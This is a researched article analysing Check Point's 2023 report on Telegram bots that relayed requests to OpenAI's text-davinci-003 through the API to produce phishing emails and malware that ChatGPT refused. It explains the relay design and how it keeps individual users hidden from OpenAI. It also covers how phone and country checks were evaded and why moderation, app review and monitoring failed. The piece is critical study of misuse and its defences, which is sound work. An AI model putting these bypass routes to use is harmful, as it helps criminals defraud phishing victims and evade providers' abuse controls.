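# Check Point's 2023 report on Telegram bots that used the OpenAI API to get around ChatGPT's safeguards

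## ChatGPT, the OpenAI API and criminal forums before February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Check Point Research, the research arm of the Israeli security company Check Point, reported that someone on a criminal forum was selling access to a Telegram bot that wrote phishing emails and malware code on request. The bot passed its customers' messages to models made by OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, through OpenAI's interface for software developers. According to Check Point, this interface had few if any of the barriers that made ChatGPT refuse such requests. OpenAI offered the interface to any developer, but its rules prohibited using it for these purposes. ChatGPT was ten weeks old and attracting enormous public interest, and some of the press took the report as news of a break-in. Digital Trends' *Great, hackers are now using ChatGPT to create malware* described bots that could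 "infiltrate" the interface and alter its code, although Check Point had reported neither.

### Web pages and the API

In early 2023 people could use OpenAI's models through web pages or through the API (application programming interface). The web pages were ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E 2, and the Playground, where developers tried out models. With the API, a customer's own program sends text to OpenAI's servers, receives the model's answer, and displays it wherever the customer likes. Tens of thousands of developers were already using the API in November 2021, when OpenAI dropped the waiting list and let anyone in a supported country sign up (OpenAI, 2021). The same announcement listed what customers must not generate, including malware, spam and text meant to defraud people.

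Each request to the API carries an API key, which OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* defines as "a unique code that identifies your requests to the API". OpenAI bills the account that the key belongs to. The company forbids customers to share keys, but a key works for anyone who has a copy, so people can steal or sell them.

OpenAI charged by the token, a piece of a word; 1,000 tokens make about 750 words of English. On 15 January 2023, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed Davinci, its most capable family of language models, at $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, counting both the request and the answer. At that rate, a 50-word request that produced a 300-word email cost a little under one cent. New customers got $18 of free credit to use within three months, enough for 900,000 Davinci tokens, or about 675,000 words. OpenAI set a spending limit on new accounts and asked developers to submit an app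 for review before releasing it to the public.

The Playground was a web page that gave access to the API's models, and OpenAI billed its use as API use. In late 2022, the newsletter Why Try AI explained how to sign up, pick the newest Davinci model from a menu and try it for free. Anyone with a browser and an account could therefore use a model other than ChatGPT without writing code.

### ChatGPT and text-davinci-003

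That newest Davinci model was text-davinci-003, which the Telegram bots reportedly used. OpenAI announced it on 28 November 2022, two days before it launched ChatGPT. Many people called text-davinci-003 a GPT-3 model, and Check Point wrote only "GPT-3" when it described the bots. But OpenAI's own index of models placed it in the GPT-3.5 series, according to a passage Yutong quoted on a Microsoft help forum in *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* ChatGPT came out of the same series.

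OpenAI also trained both models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, VentureBeat reported at the time. In this method, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI wanted different behaviour from each model, however. text-davinci-003 built on InstructGPT, a group of models that OpenAI had tuned earlier in 2022 to carry out written instructions. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described it as largely equivalent to those models, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*.

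For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) added conversations to the training data, with human trainers writing both sides. It wanted a model that would admit mistakes, challenge false premises and reject inappropriate requests. The launch post compared how ChatGPT and InstructGPT answered a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus had come and was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506, but offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI also used a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content, and it acknowledged that ChatGPT would still sometimes respond to harmful instructions.

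OpenAI did not yet offer ChatGPT's model through its API. It said in a notice on its developer forum that there was no official ChatGPT API, that unofficial ones broke its terms of service, and that the existing API could do "very similar tasks" in the meantime. In January 2023 logankilpatrick, posting for OpenAI on the same forum, invited developers to sign up for updates on a ChatGPT API. One person replied, "I love ChatGPT, but it seems to be more restrictive than GPT-3."

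OpenAI released the ChatGPT model on its API as gpt-3.5-turbo on 1 March 2023, three weeks after Check Point's report. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* called it "the same model used in the ChatGPT product" and priced it at a tenth of the price of the existing GPT-3.5 models. The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023) noted that until then even subscribers who paid $20 a month could use ChatGPT only on the web. A bot that ran on the official API in early February was therefore not running ChatGPT, even if its seller said it was.

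### Telegram bots

Telegram is a messaging app that lets outside developers run automated accounts called bots. Telegram's introduction for developers, *Bots*, describes a bot as an account that needs no phone number and connects to its owner's server. When a user messages the bot, Telegram delivers the message to that server, where the owner's software determines the response. The software can do almost anything, from converting files to running a shop.

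A relay bot's server takes the user's message, attaches the owner's API key, sends the request to a model, and posts the answer in the chat. OpenAI sees only one customer, the key's owner, and charges them for every token. The user needs no OpenAI account, so they avoid the checks OpenAI makes when someone opens one. Legitimate products also use this design. Snapchat's My AI, which Snap launched in early 2023, put OpenAI's API behind Snapchat's own chat window.

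Telegram users have to find a bot and message it first, so the bot's owner needs somewhere to advertise. The owners that Check Point wrote about advertised on hacking forums, which its researchers were already reading.

### Check Point's earlier posts

The February report was the latest in a series of Check Point posts about ChatGPT and crime. The series began on 19 December 2022 with *OpwnAI* (Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen, 2022), which described an experiment by Check Point staff. They tried to produce a full "infection flow", every step from the first message to a victim through to control of the victim's computer, without writing any of the code themselves. ChatGPT wrote an email that posed as a message from a hosting company, then revised it to get the recipient to download an Excel file. It also wrote the macro, a small program inside the spreadsheet, which was crude at first but improved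 after some back and forth. For the last stage, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's model for translating English into code, to write a basic reverse shell, a program that makes the victim's machine connect to the attacker and accept commands. They then combined the pieces and ran them.

In December ChatGPT wrote that phishing email, showing only a notice that the content might violate OpenAI's policy. In February Check Point reported that ChatGPT would not write a phishing email impersonating a bank. Either OpenAI had tightened the chatbot since December or the answer depended heavily on how the request was worded; Check Point did not say which. Ben-Moshe and colleagues also used the API in the December experiment. They built a program to run on an infected computer, send plain-English instructions to Codex through the API, and run whatever code came back. Check Point had therefore already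 obtained malicious code through the API seven weeks before it reported criminals doing so. The researchers added that simple procedures could defend against everything they had shown.

The next post, Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), published on 6 January, described what people were actually doing, using three cases from underground forums.

The first was a thread of 29 December titled "ChatGPT – Benefits of Malware". Its author had used ChatGPT to recreate malware from published descriptions, and shared a program that searches a computer for files of 12 common types, copies and compresses them, and uploads them to a server. Check Point examined the code and confirmed that it was a basic file stealer. The program did not encrypt the upload, so third parties might also have obtained the stolen files.

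In the second case, a forum member called USDoD posted an encryption script on 21 December and called it the first script he had ever created. When another member remarked that it looked like OpenAI's code, USDoD said OpenAI had helped him finish it. Check Point called the script a "hodgepodge" of signing, encryption and decryption functions, harmless as it stood. Someone who fixed its faults could turn it into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

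In the third case, a forum user posted a thread on New Year's Eve promising to show how ChatGPT could create a dark web marketplace, a site for trading stolen or illegal goods. But the code the user published looked up current cryptocurrency prices, which is a small and harmless part of such a site.

Check Point Research judged the tools "pretty basic" and thought it too early to say whether ChatGPT would become a favourite among criminals. That seems right on the evidence. Its claim that many of the criminals using OpenAI's tools had no development skills at all is less convincing. USDoD fits that description, but the file stealer's author had previously shared several scripts and a C++ program for phishing, and Check Point itself called him tech-oriented.

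Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot* also found forum members sharing "buggy but functional malware" within days of ChatGPT's launch, alongside money-making schemes. The company judged that none of it was as serious as ransomware or data extortion. It also noted that USDoD and another forum member, 0x27, were using articles about the malicious use of ChatGPT, some of them based on Check Point's research, to build their reputations on the forum. All evidence of this type calls for some caution, because a person who posts AI-written malware on a forum may be looking for an audience more than for victims, and a person who advertises a service has an incentive to oversell it.

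### Blocked countries

OpenAI did not serve Russia, and Check Point Research's third post, *Russian Hackers Attempt to Bypass OpenAI’s Restrictions for Malicious Use of ChatGPT*, published in mid-January 2023, showed forum members looking for ways around this. A longer version, which Mid-East.Info's *OPWNAI* reprinted, listed the obstacles: the user's IP address, which reveals the country; a phone number, to which OpenAI sent a code; and, for paid API access, a payment card.

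The phone check was the cheapest to get past. Online services rent out a number in a permitted country for long enough to receive one text message, and forum members put the price at 6 roubles, about $0.09. Tech Monitor reported a price of 2 cents. Russian-language tutorials explained how to use these services to register for ChatGPT, and Check Point said it had confirmed that people were doing so. Payment was harder, and one forum member who could not buy API access with a Russian card asked how best to use a stolen one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Try to Bypass ChatGPT's Restrictions For Malicious Purposes* quotes Sergey Shykevich, who managed Check Point's threat intelligence group, as saying that getting around the country restrictions was "not extremely difficult".

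Check Point believed that these people "most likely" wanted ChatGPT for their criminal work. That is a fair guess for some of them, since one thread discussed using ChatGPT to write malware and another member proposed to pay with a stolen card. The tutorials are weaker evidence of criminal intent, because a student in Moscow who wanted help with an essay also needed a foreign phone number.

Many people outside Russia were also blocked from using ChatGPT. Security Today's *Russian Hackers Attempting to Use ChatGPT for Malicious Use* (2023) listed China, Egypt, Iran and Ukraine among the other blocked countries, and Vice cited a list from the Ukrainian blog Mezha Media that added Afghanistan, Belarus and Venezuela. Mykhailo Fedorov, a vice prime minister of Ukraine, asked OpenAI on Twitter to open ChatGPT to Ukrainians. Mezha Media's editor complained that OpenAI had also closed the API to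 Ukrainian developers. OpenAI told Vice that conditions in certain countries made it difficult or impossible to offer its technology there "in a way that is consistent with our mission", and that it was working to add more places.

These obstacles created a market for resold access that had nothing to do with phishing or malware. Recorded Future found a member of XSS, a leading Russian-language criminal forum, asking for an OpenAI API key that did not require a verified phone number, because his Russian number would not work. A relay bot solves this problem because its owner has already dealt with phone verification and card payment. A developer called shliamb later openly published the code for such a Telegram bot, intended for people "forced to stay in a country under sanctions" whose VPNs kept failing. Users could top up their balance in cryptocurrency.

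The trade has lasted for years. *The Game is Over* (www1.ru, May 2026) described a Russian grey market in places on team subscriptions, ready-made accounts and API keys. Sellers distributed these through automated Telegram bots, and the market shrank only when OpenAI began to check logins, payment cards and locations more closely. Most of those customers presumably wanted ordinary ChatGPT with its safeguards in place. The bot that Check Point found in February 2023 was advertised as free of restrictions, but it also gave buyers in Russia a way to get access at all. The number of people using such a bot would therefore not be evidence of how many wanted malware.

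## What Check Point found: a paid Telegram bot and a script

Check Point's post of 7 February consists of a few paragraphs and nine figures, most of them screenshots. The company argues that criminals were turning to the API because ChatGPT had become harder to misuse.

The first screenshot shows a criminal using ChatGPT, not the API, to "improve" an infostealer from 2019. Infostealers are malware that copies files or passwords from a victim's computer and sends them to the attacker. Check Point Research said the code was not complicated or difficult to create. The example fits the argument poorly, because ChatGPT helped with malware here, but a few lines later Check Point wrote that ChatGPT would not create malware when asked. Perhaps a request to tidy up existing code did not look malicious.

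Check Point showed screenshots of ChatGPT refusing abusive requests, then described "active chatter" on underground forums about using the API to get around ChatGPT's limits, which it said people mostly did by building Telegram bots. The only screenshot of this chatter has a caption about Russian cybercriminals who "show an interest" in connecting ChatGPT to their Telegram channels through the API. Being interested doesn't mean they had done it, and people in Russia had ordinary reasons to want such a connection.

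### The bot

The report's main evidence is an underground forum advertisement for a new Telegram bot service that used the OpenAI API "without any limitations and restrictions". Two more screenshots show a phishing email and malware code generated by such a bot. Another shows that customers got 20 free queries and then paid $5.50 for every 100.

The press, not Check Point, named the model the bots used. TechTarget's *How hackers can abuse ChatGPT to create malware*, which quotes Check Point's Sergey Shykevich at length, identified it as text-davinci-003. The Philippine news site Rappler did too, crediting Ars Technica. Neither outlet explained how anyone had established this, but it is very plausible given which models the API offered at the time.

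It is less clear who produced the two samples. CPS-VO's *Cybercriminals Bypass OpenAI's Restrictions on Malicious Use*, a summary of an InfoRiskToday article, says Check Point's researchers tested the bot themselves, telling it to write a phishing email that posed as a bank's and a script that would upload PDF files to a server. But PC Gamer's *Oops, ChatGPT can be hacked to offer illicit AI-generated content including malware* says the sellers gave potential customers examples of the harmful things the bot could do. Check Point's captions fit either account. If Check Point ran the tests, the screenshots are decent evidence that the bot worked, though they show researchers using it, not criminals. Samples supplied by the seller would be advertising, and so weaker evidence.

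The bot's email is stronger evidence than its code that the bot got around ChatGPT's safeguards, because Check Point had named a phishing email impersonating a bank as something ChatGPT would not write. Many offices have a script that uploads PDFs to a server, and it becomes a tool for theft only when someone runs it on a computer that isn't theirs. If the code sample was a script like that, ChatGPT might well have written it too, given a neutral request.

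### The script

Check Point's second example was a "basic script" that a cybercriminal had created and advertised. It sent requests directly to the API, without Telegram or a paid intermediary. Anyone who ran it would have needed an API key.

Check Point said the script bypassed OpenAI's anti-abuse restrictions, which makes it sound cleverer than it probably was. Every program that uses the API reaches the model without going through ChatGPT, including the products of the well-known brands that Check Point's post pictured as legitimate customers. The script's author had written an ordinary API client and used it for a prohibited purpose.

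### One request through the relay

Suppose a buyer wants an email that looks like it came from a bank. They type the request in a chat with the bot, and it goes first to Telegram's servers. According to Telegram's *Bots FAQ*, the seller's server can either keep checking Telegram for new messages or have Telegram forward each one to a web address the seller has registered.

The seller's software then has to check whether the buyer has any queries left. If so, it forwards the text to OpenAI under the seller's API key, specifies which model to use, and posts the answer in the chat. These steps are inferred from how such a bot has to work, because Check Point did not report examining the seller's server.

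Buyers cannot tell which model wrote the answers they get and have to take the seller's word for it. They also give a stranger on a criminal forum a written account of what they are planning. A bot receives every message in its private chats, so the seller could keep all of them. Telegram's current *Terms of Service for Bots* make the bot's operator responsible for storing and handling whatever users send. The seller would get a buyer's phone number only if the buyer chose to share it.

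Telegram stores chats with bots on its servers, as it does other cloud chats, and links each user's ID to a phone number, according to its *Apple Privacy Labels Explained*. It does not check the names people display. A careful buyer could have registered with a rented number, as forum members were already doing to get into ChatGPT.

OpenAI receives the full text of each request, so it could see that someone wanted a phishing email, but not who, because all the buyers' requests arrived mixed together under the seller's key. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* asks developers to attach a string that stands for each user, preferably a scrambled version of a username or email address, and notes that an earlier "user" field served the same purpose. But even in 2026, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes these identifiers as "recommended but not required". A seller of phishing emails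 had no reason to send them, and could have made them up.

This matters most when OpenAI wants to stop the abuse. With accurate user identifiers, it can block one user without affecting the developer's other customers. Otherwise it can only act against the seller's account, which cuts off every buyer but leaves them unidentified and free to move to another bot, or to return to the same one once the seller finds another API key.

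### What the seller could earn

The seller charged $5.50 per 100 queries, or 5.5 cents each. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of its retired models, confirms that text-davinci-003 cost 2 cents per 1,000 tokens, the usual Davinci price. The seller's margin also depends on the length of a typical query, which Check Point did not give. This calculation assumes 700 tokens for the request and answer together, or about 525 English words, which is enough for a short instruction and a fairly long email.

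On that assumption, each query cost the seller 1.4 cents. A hundred queries cost $1.40, which left the seller $4.10. The table shows how the result changes with the length of the exchange.

| Tokens per query (request and answer) | Approximate English words | OpenAI's charge for 100 queries | Left from $5.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 | 260 | $0.70 | $4.80 |
| 700 | 525 | $1.40 | $4.10 |
| 1,500 | 1,125 | $3.00 | $2.50 |
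| 2,750 | 2,060 | $5.50 | $0.00 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | $8.00 | −$2.50 |

The seller broke even at 2,750 tokens a query. The last row is about the most that one call could use, according to a reply in *Prices of API GPT-3 Davinci-003 unclear after use*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A buyer who always asked for the longest possible output would therefore have cost the seller money, but few buyers would need a phishing email of 3,000 words. Longer conversations were a more realistic risk, because if the bot resent earlier messages with each new one to give the model context, the seller paid for those tokens again every time.

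The 20 free queries cost the seller 28 cents per person, at 1.4 cents each, so the $4.10 left from one paid block would cover free trials for 14 people. If fewer than about one in 14 of the people who tried the bot bought a block, and nobody bought a second, the seller lost money.

The seller's real costs are unknown. They include a cheap server and the work of replacing accounts that OpenAI closed, but they could still have been lower than the table shows. A new account came with $18 of free credit, enough for about 1,285 queries of 700 tokens, which the seller could have sold for about $70. A seller using a stolen key would have paid OpenAI nothing.

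Buyers paid roughly four times what OpenAI charged for the same text. They could have used the same model in OpenAI's Playground, at first for free, but the bot let them avoid OpenAI's sign-up checks and keep their names out of the company's records.

A markup that large tends to attract competitors. *Malla* (Lin, 2024), a study of criminal chatbot services, lists a later service called DarkGPT at $0.78 for 50 messages, or under 1.6 cents each, and reports evidence that it ran on the same model. That price would barely cover the API cost of a 700-token exchange. OpenAI shut down the model, text-davinci-003, on 4 January 2024, so nobody could have kept selling it after that.

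### How far the evidence goes

Anyone with an OpenAI account and a few cents of credit could have tested Check Point's technical claim by asking text-davinci-003 to write a bank phishing email. Check Point had also got malicious code from another OpenAI model through the API in December. Shykevich told TechTarget that the barriers on ChatGPT were "not in place mostly" for people who used the models through the API.

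The claim that criminals were taking this up is much weaker. Check Point gave no number of buyers, named no victim, and did not connect any real phishing campaign to the bot. The number of bots is also uncertain, because the post refers to "these bots" but describes only one advertisement. NCN Online's *Cybercriminals turn to Telegram bots to bypass ChatGPT restrictions*, which reads like Check Point's press release, mentions "advertisements of Telegram bots" and "scripts" in the plural, but then refers to "the creators of the bot" and gives the same single price. A reader can be fairly confident that at least one person was trying to sell this service in early February 2023, but whether anyone paid for it is unknown.

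Check Point sells security products, so it gains when companies worry about new kinds of attack. Its emphasis therefore deserves scrutiny, though there is little reason to think it invented the advertisement. But when TechTarget asked Shykevich about the quality of the output, he said Check Point had not seen the models create "something really sophisticated". He expected mainly that more people would try to develop malicious tools and that skilled attackers would save money.

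Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told TechTarget that attackers could already generate this type of malware in a way that was probably more effective and safer for them. A relay bot is especially risky for the buyer because it leaves copies of the request with a stranger and on Telegram's servers. Matt Lewis, the firm's commercial research director, thought the language of AI-written phishing emails was good enough that people might no longer spot them as they used to. If the bot was worth $5.50 to anyone, it was probably for writing these emails, especially to people who could not write convincing English themselves.

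### What the press made of it

The seller used the API as OpenAI had designed it, but broke OpenAI's rules about what people may generate with it. A customer sends text to the API and gets text back, which changes nothing on OpenAI's side. Nobody had hacked ChatGPT, although Digital Trends described a break-in and PC Gamer's headline said that ChatGPT "can be hacked".

Other outlets described the bots as unlocking ChatGPT. PC Gamer wrote of a "restriction-free version of ChatGPT", and CybersecAsia's *ChatGPT, write a phishing email to impersonate a big bank* described a "weaponized ChatGPT service". TechRadar's *ChatGPT is again being used to create malicious content* presented the API as a second way into the chatbot. It also called the restrictions "non-existent", though Check Point had written of "very few if any" anti-abuse measures. Even TechTarget, which named the right model, called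 ChatGPT "simply a user interface" for OpenAI's models. ChatGPT ran on its own model, not the one the bots reportedly used.

Check Point is partly to blame for this. Its post explains the difference between the web pages and the API clearly enough, but its description of the price says that cybercriminals "can use ChatGPT for 20 free queries". Tech Wire Asia's *How Telegram bots are bypassing ChatGPT restrictions for malicious purposes* repeated the slip almost word for word.

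PC Gamer and Digital Trends also mixed up the two examples. Both said the script wrote phishing emails that impersonate a business, but Check Point had attributed the phishing email to a Telegram bot and presented the script as a tool for developing malware. PC Gamer's own picture caption attributes the email to the bot. Both outlets also said the script was on the code-sharing site GitHub. If so, anyone with an API key could have got most of what the bot's customers were paying for without charge.

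## Why the API allowed what ChatGPT refused, and how OpenAI responded

By early 2023, OpenAI had used four main controls against misuse of its models, none of which kept the Telegram bot from going on sale. The company trained some models to refuse harmful requests, gave developers a free classifier that flagged prohibited text, reviewed apps before developers released them, and monitored API traffic to find accounts to ban.

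### Refusal training

The bot reportedly ran on text-davinci-003, which built on InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT on feedback from about 40 contractors. When a user asks for something harmful, a model can't be both helpful and harmless. The researchers put helpfulness first during training, but asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they graded the finished models.

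Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their InstructGPT models was that the models usually followed instructions "even if that could lead to harm in the real world". InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size when told to be as biased as possible. GPT-3 often needed careful prompting to do a task at all, so a model that did the task when asked was also easier to misuse.

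The researchers did not train the model to refuse because whether a text is harmful depends on how someone uses it. Toxic text, for example, can help train a toxicity detector. Earlier in the project, they had asked contractors to mark potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this required too much guesswork about how customers would use the text. Phishing emails raise the same difficulty, since companies send fake ones to test their own staff.

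In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that models trained to follow instructions were now the default on the API. The company warned that this training might make them easier to misuse, and said that getting models to refuse reliably was an open research problem. Jan Leike of OpenAI made a similar point in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*. OpenAI said it would continue to review apps built on the API before launch, provide content filters and monitor for misuse.

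By the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT ten months later, it had "made efforts to make the model refuse inappropriate requests". It released text-davinci-003 the same week, but seems to have trained that model much more like InstructGPT than like ChatGPT. OpenAI classes text-davinci-003 as an InstructGPT model in its list of retired models, and *GPT-4 API general availability* (July 2023) describes the model's replacement as "an InstructGPT-style model, trained similarly to text-davinci-003". This evidence is indirect, and OpenAI may have taught text-davinci-003 to refuse some requests. But a model trained with InstructGPT's priorities would probably write a phishing email when asked.

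### The Moderation endpoint

OpenAI released its Moderation endpoint in August 2022. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explained that a developer's software sends the endpoint a piece of text, and the endpoint assesses whether the text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. The developer decides what to do with the result. One customer, Inworld, used the endpoint to keep its AI characters appropriate for their audiences.

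The endpoint helps developers who want to control what their users generate. The seller of the Telegram bot advertised its lack of restrictions and had no reason to call the endpoint.

Calling OpenAI's moderation endpoint would have made little difference, because it did not check for fraud or malware. In November 2021 OpenAI had barred customers from generating nine kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult, political, spam, deception and malware. The endpoint covered four of them. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also defined a harassment category, but held it back from the endpoint while they improved it. Their scheme has no category for spam, deception or malware, the three kinds of banned content that a phishing and malware service would produce.

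One likely reason is that fraud is hard to recognise from the text alone. Context matters even for threats. Markov and colleagues gave the example of "I will kill you", which their system would label as violent although it might come from a novel. Phishing is even harder to recognise, because a good phishing email reads like a real email from a bank.

### Were the limits in the interface or the model?

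The evidence suggests that ChatGPT's refusals came mostly from the model, although Check Point's *Cybercriminals bypass ChatGPT restrictions to generate malicious content* (2023) placed the restrictions "within ChatGPT's user interface". If that were literally true, anyone who reached the model another way could have got whatever they asked for.

ChatGPT's interface included a filter that used OpenAI's moderation tool. But the public version of that tool did not check for fraud or malware, so it probably did not produce the refusals that Check Point described. Check Point also labels them "ChatGPT responses" in a caption, which suggests that the model wrote them.

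The Playground is another problem for Check Point's account. Check Point listed it next to ChatGPT as a web user interface, but it let people use text-davinci-003 in a browser. Someone who asked for a phishing email there would presumably have got much the same answer as the bot's customers. The answer depended on which model people used, and both the Playground and the API offered one that OpenAI had not trained to refuse in the way ChatGPT did.

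In Check Point's December experiment, ChatGPT wrote a phishing email, but a policy notice came with it, which suggests that something in the interface had flagged the email. The filter may have caught it by accident, or ChatGPT's version of the filter may have checked for more than the public endpoint did.

Check Point was still right that people could use the API to get content that ChatGPT refused to produce. Its mistake about where the limits were matters mainly for how OpenAI could fix the problem. If the limits had been part of a web page, OpenAI would have had to build new ones for the API. Because they were largely in the model, OpenAI could bring them to the API by offering that model there.

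### Review before launch

OpenAI opened the API in June 2020 as a private beta, and every app had to pass a review before going live (OpenAI, 2020). Reviewers asked who would use the app, how risky it was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended it was. OpenAI considered apps that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt "especially susceptible to misuse". A relay bot is about as open-ended as an app can be, and a reviewer who knew what this one was for would surely have rejected it.

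OpenAI relaxed these requirements in three steps. It announced the first in November 2021, and the change log in its *Usage policies* (2025) records the other two.

| Date | What a developer had to do before opening an app to users |
| --- | --- |
| June 2020 | Get into the private beta, then pass a review |
| 18 November 2021 | Sign up without a waiting list, then pass a review |
| 25 October 2022 | Submit the app for review, but launch without waiting for approval |
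| 9 November 2022 | Follow the policies; OpenAI no longer required developers to register apps |

Developers discussed the October change in *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One explained that developers now assessed themselves and launched at their own risk. Another liked the speed but worried about spending months on an app and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules.

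The bot's seller did not have to pass a review in February 2023, because OpenAI had stopped requiring registration three months earlier, 19 days before it announced text-davinci-003.

The old review might not have stopped the bot either. The seller could have lied on the form or never filled it in, because developers already had a working API key while building an app. OpenAI's spending limit on new accounts would have restricted an unapproved service, but at roughly 1.4 cents a query, even a small allowance would cover many queries. The waiting list was probably the bigger obstacle because it kept people from getting a key at all, but OpenAI had ended it more than a year before.

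### The Singapore phishing experiment

A team from Singapore's Government Technology Agency had already shown that OpenAI's API could help with phishing. They presented the work, *Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021), at the Black Hat security conference in August 2021. They had permission to send simulated phishing emails and wanted to see how much of the job AI services could do.

The team ran a target's public profiles and blog posts through Humantic AI, a commercial service that analyses personality for recruiters and sales staff. They turned its advice into plain instructions for an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, which wrote the email. In one email to a target in Singapore, the model cited the country's data protection law, apparently without being prompted to. The email also contained an invented link and a deadline that had already passed, so the team still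 had to edit it.

The team ran three exercises, sending AI-written emails to 25, 117 and 10 people and human-written ones to groups of the same size. The AI emails did significantly better in two exercises and slightly worse in the third, according to SC Media's *AI-as-a-service tools craft spear-phishing emails with minimal human input*. Up to 60% of targets clicked in the first exercise when the emails were personalised, but Lim and colleagues list only five targets for the personalised stage, so the figure appears to mean three people. They also had no personalised human-written emails for comparison. The experiment is better evidence that the model saved work than that it wrote more persuasive emails than a person could.

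OpenAI answered, in Entrepreneur's paraphrase, that it monitored every request for GPT-3 access and checked production use before a product went live. That was its policy in 2021. But someone who only wants phishing emails does not need to launch a product. They can generate the emails with their own key and send them by other means, so a review of finished apps would not detect them. The script that Check Point found worked the same way.

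Lim and colleagues thought OpenAI had "strong processes". They reported that approval for the beta took between five days and six months, and that OpenAI reviewed apps again before launch. They were more worried about other providers, which might offer free sign-up and instant access. OpenAI ended its waiting list three months after their talk.

### Usage monitoring

With the review gone, OpenAI relied more on monitoring, which did not need the seller's cooperation. It had some experience with this, and said in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3.

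People who misused OpenAI's API often did so in ways the company had not prepared for. It had expected political disinformation and malware written with Codex, but it also found spam promoting dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had sometimes been slow to act where it had no clear policy. It had also limited the length of outputs to hinder long disinformation articles, but a pilot study found that this barely affected policy violations.

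Of the four controls, monitoring had the best chance of stopping the bot. A single request for a bank email may look innocent, but the seller's account would have sent OpenAI many of these, along with requests for malware. But OpenAI could act only after the bot had started serving customers.

Nobody has reported whether OpenAI closed the seller's account. The bot's existence shows that nothing had blocked its requests as they came in, but it is not strong evidence that monitoring had failed, because Check Point described the bot as newly created. Check Point's statement that the API had "very few if any anti-abuse measures in place" was right about what the bot's customers would encounter, but those customers could not have seen any monitoring by OpenAI.

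### What OpenAI did in February and March 2023

Ars Technica emailed OpenAI to ask whether it knew of Check Point's findings and whether it planned to change the API. OpenAI did not immediately respond, according to Rappler. The company made two relevant changes over the next three weeks, but did not mention Check Point when it announced them.

On 15 February, OpenAI merged its separate rules on content and on permitted uses into a single set of usage policies, with more specific guidance for industries it considered high risk. The change came eight days after the report and may have been connected to it, but no source establishes this. The new policies would have made little difference to the bot, because the seller was already breaking the existing rules.

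On 1 March OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo. This was the change most likely to affect bots like this one, but OpenAI had been planning it since at least January, before Check Point's report.

A 700-token query cost 0.14 cents on the new model, compared with 1.4 cents on text-davinci-003, so the owner of an ordinary relay bot had a strong reason to switch. Someone selling phishing emails had to weigh that saving against the new model's refusals. OpenAI kept selling text-davinci-003, so neither had to switch.

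In the same announcement, OpenAI said improvements in automated monitoring had allowed it to remove its pre-launch review, which had required developers to fill in a form and wait for approval. OpenAI would now watch the traffic from developers' apps and investigate problematic apps. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson called this "a post-hoc detection system."

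OpenAI decided to drop its app review before Check Point's report, so the decision cannot have been a response to it. According to the change log, OpenAI stopped requiring registration on 9 November. The March announcement makes the removal look more recent, but it lists it among changes made "over the past six months", which is consistent with the November date. TechCrunch wrote that OpenAI "will" remove the review, although the spokesperson it quoted used the past tense. In mid-January, OpenAI's pricing page still included an instruction to submit apps for review, probably because nobody had updated it.

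OpenAI told TechCrunch that it made the change because reviewers had approved "the overwhelming majority" of apps and its monitoring had "significantly improved" over the past year. It gave no figures for either claim.

The approval rate reasonably supports the view that the review took up a lot of honest developers' time for little benefit. It is weaker evidence of how well the review kept out dishonest developers, since some may never have applied because they expected to be turned down, and others may have lied and been approved. The claim about monitoring matters more because OpenAI was now relying on it, but outsiders had no way to check it. TechCrunch also pointed to a commercial motive. OpenAI was under pressure to make money after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment, and an automated system would let it take on more developers with less work for its staff.

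### The end of text-davinci-003

On 6 July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would retire text-davinci-003 in six months. It said it was doing this to free up computing capacity and concentrate on its chat models, which by then accounted for 97% of GPT usage on its API, but it did not mention misuse. The shutdown in January 2024 came almost 11 months after Check Point's report.

Microsoft also sold the model through its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers who had set it up before July 2023 could keep using it until 14 June 2024. OpenAI's own customers could move to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the replacement OpenAI had trained in a similar way. OpenAI scheduled that replacement to shut down on 28 September 2026.

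## Later criminal chatbots and the controls now placed on model APIs

After February 2023, sellers kept the basic design of the bot that Check Point had found but got their models from different places. Some relayed requests to a commercial API, as that bot did. Some used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Others used or resold accounts and API keys that belonged to someone else. In 2026 the security company Rapid7 still described the market as a mix of Telegram bots, wrappers around existing models, open-weight models, stolen accounts and hijacked keys.

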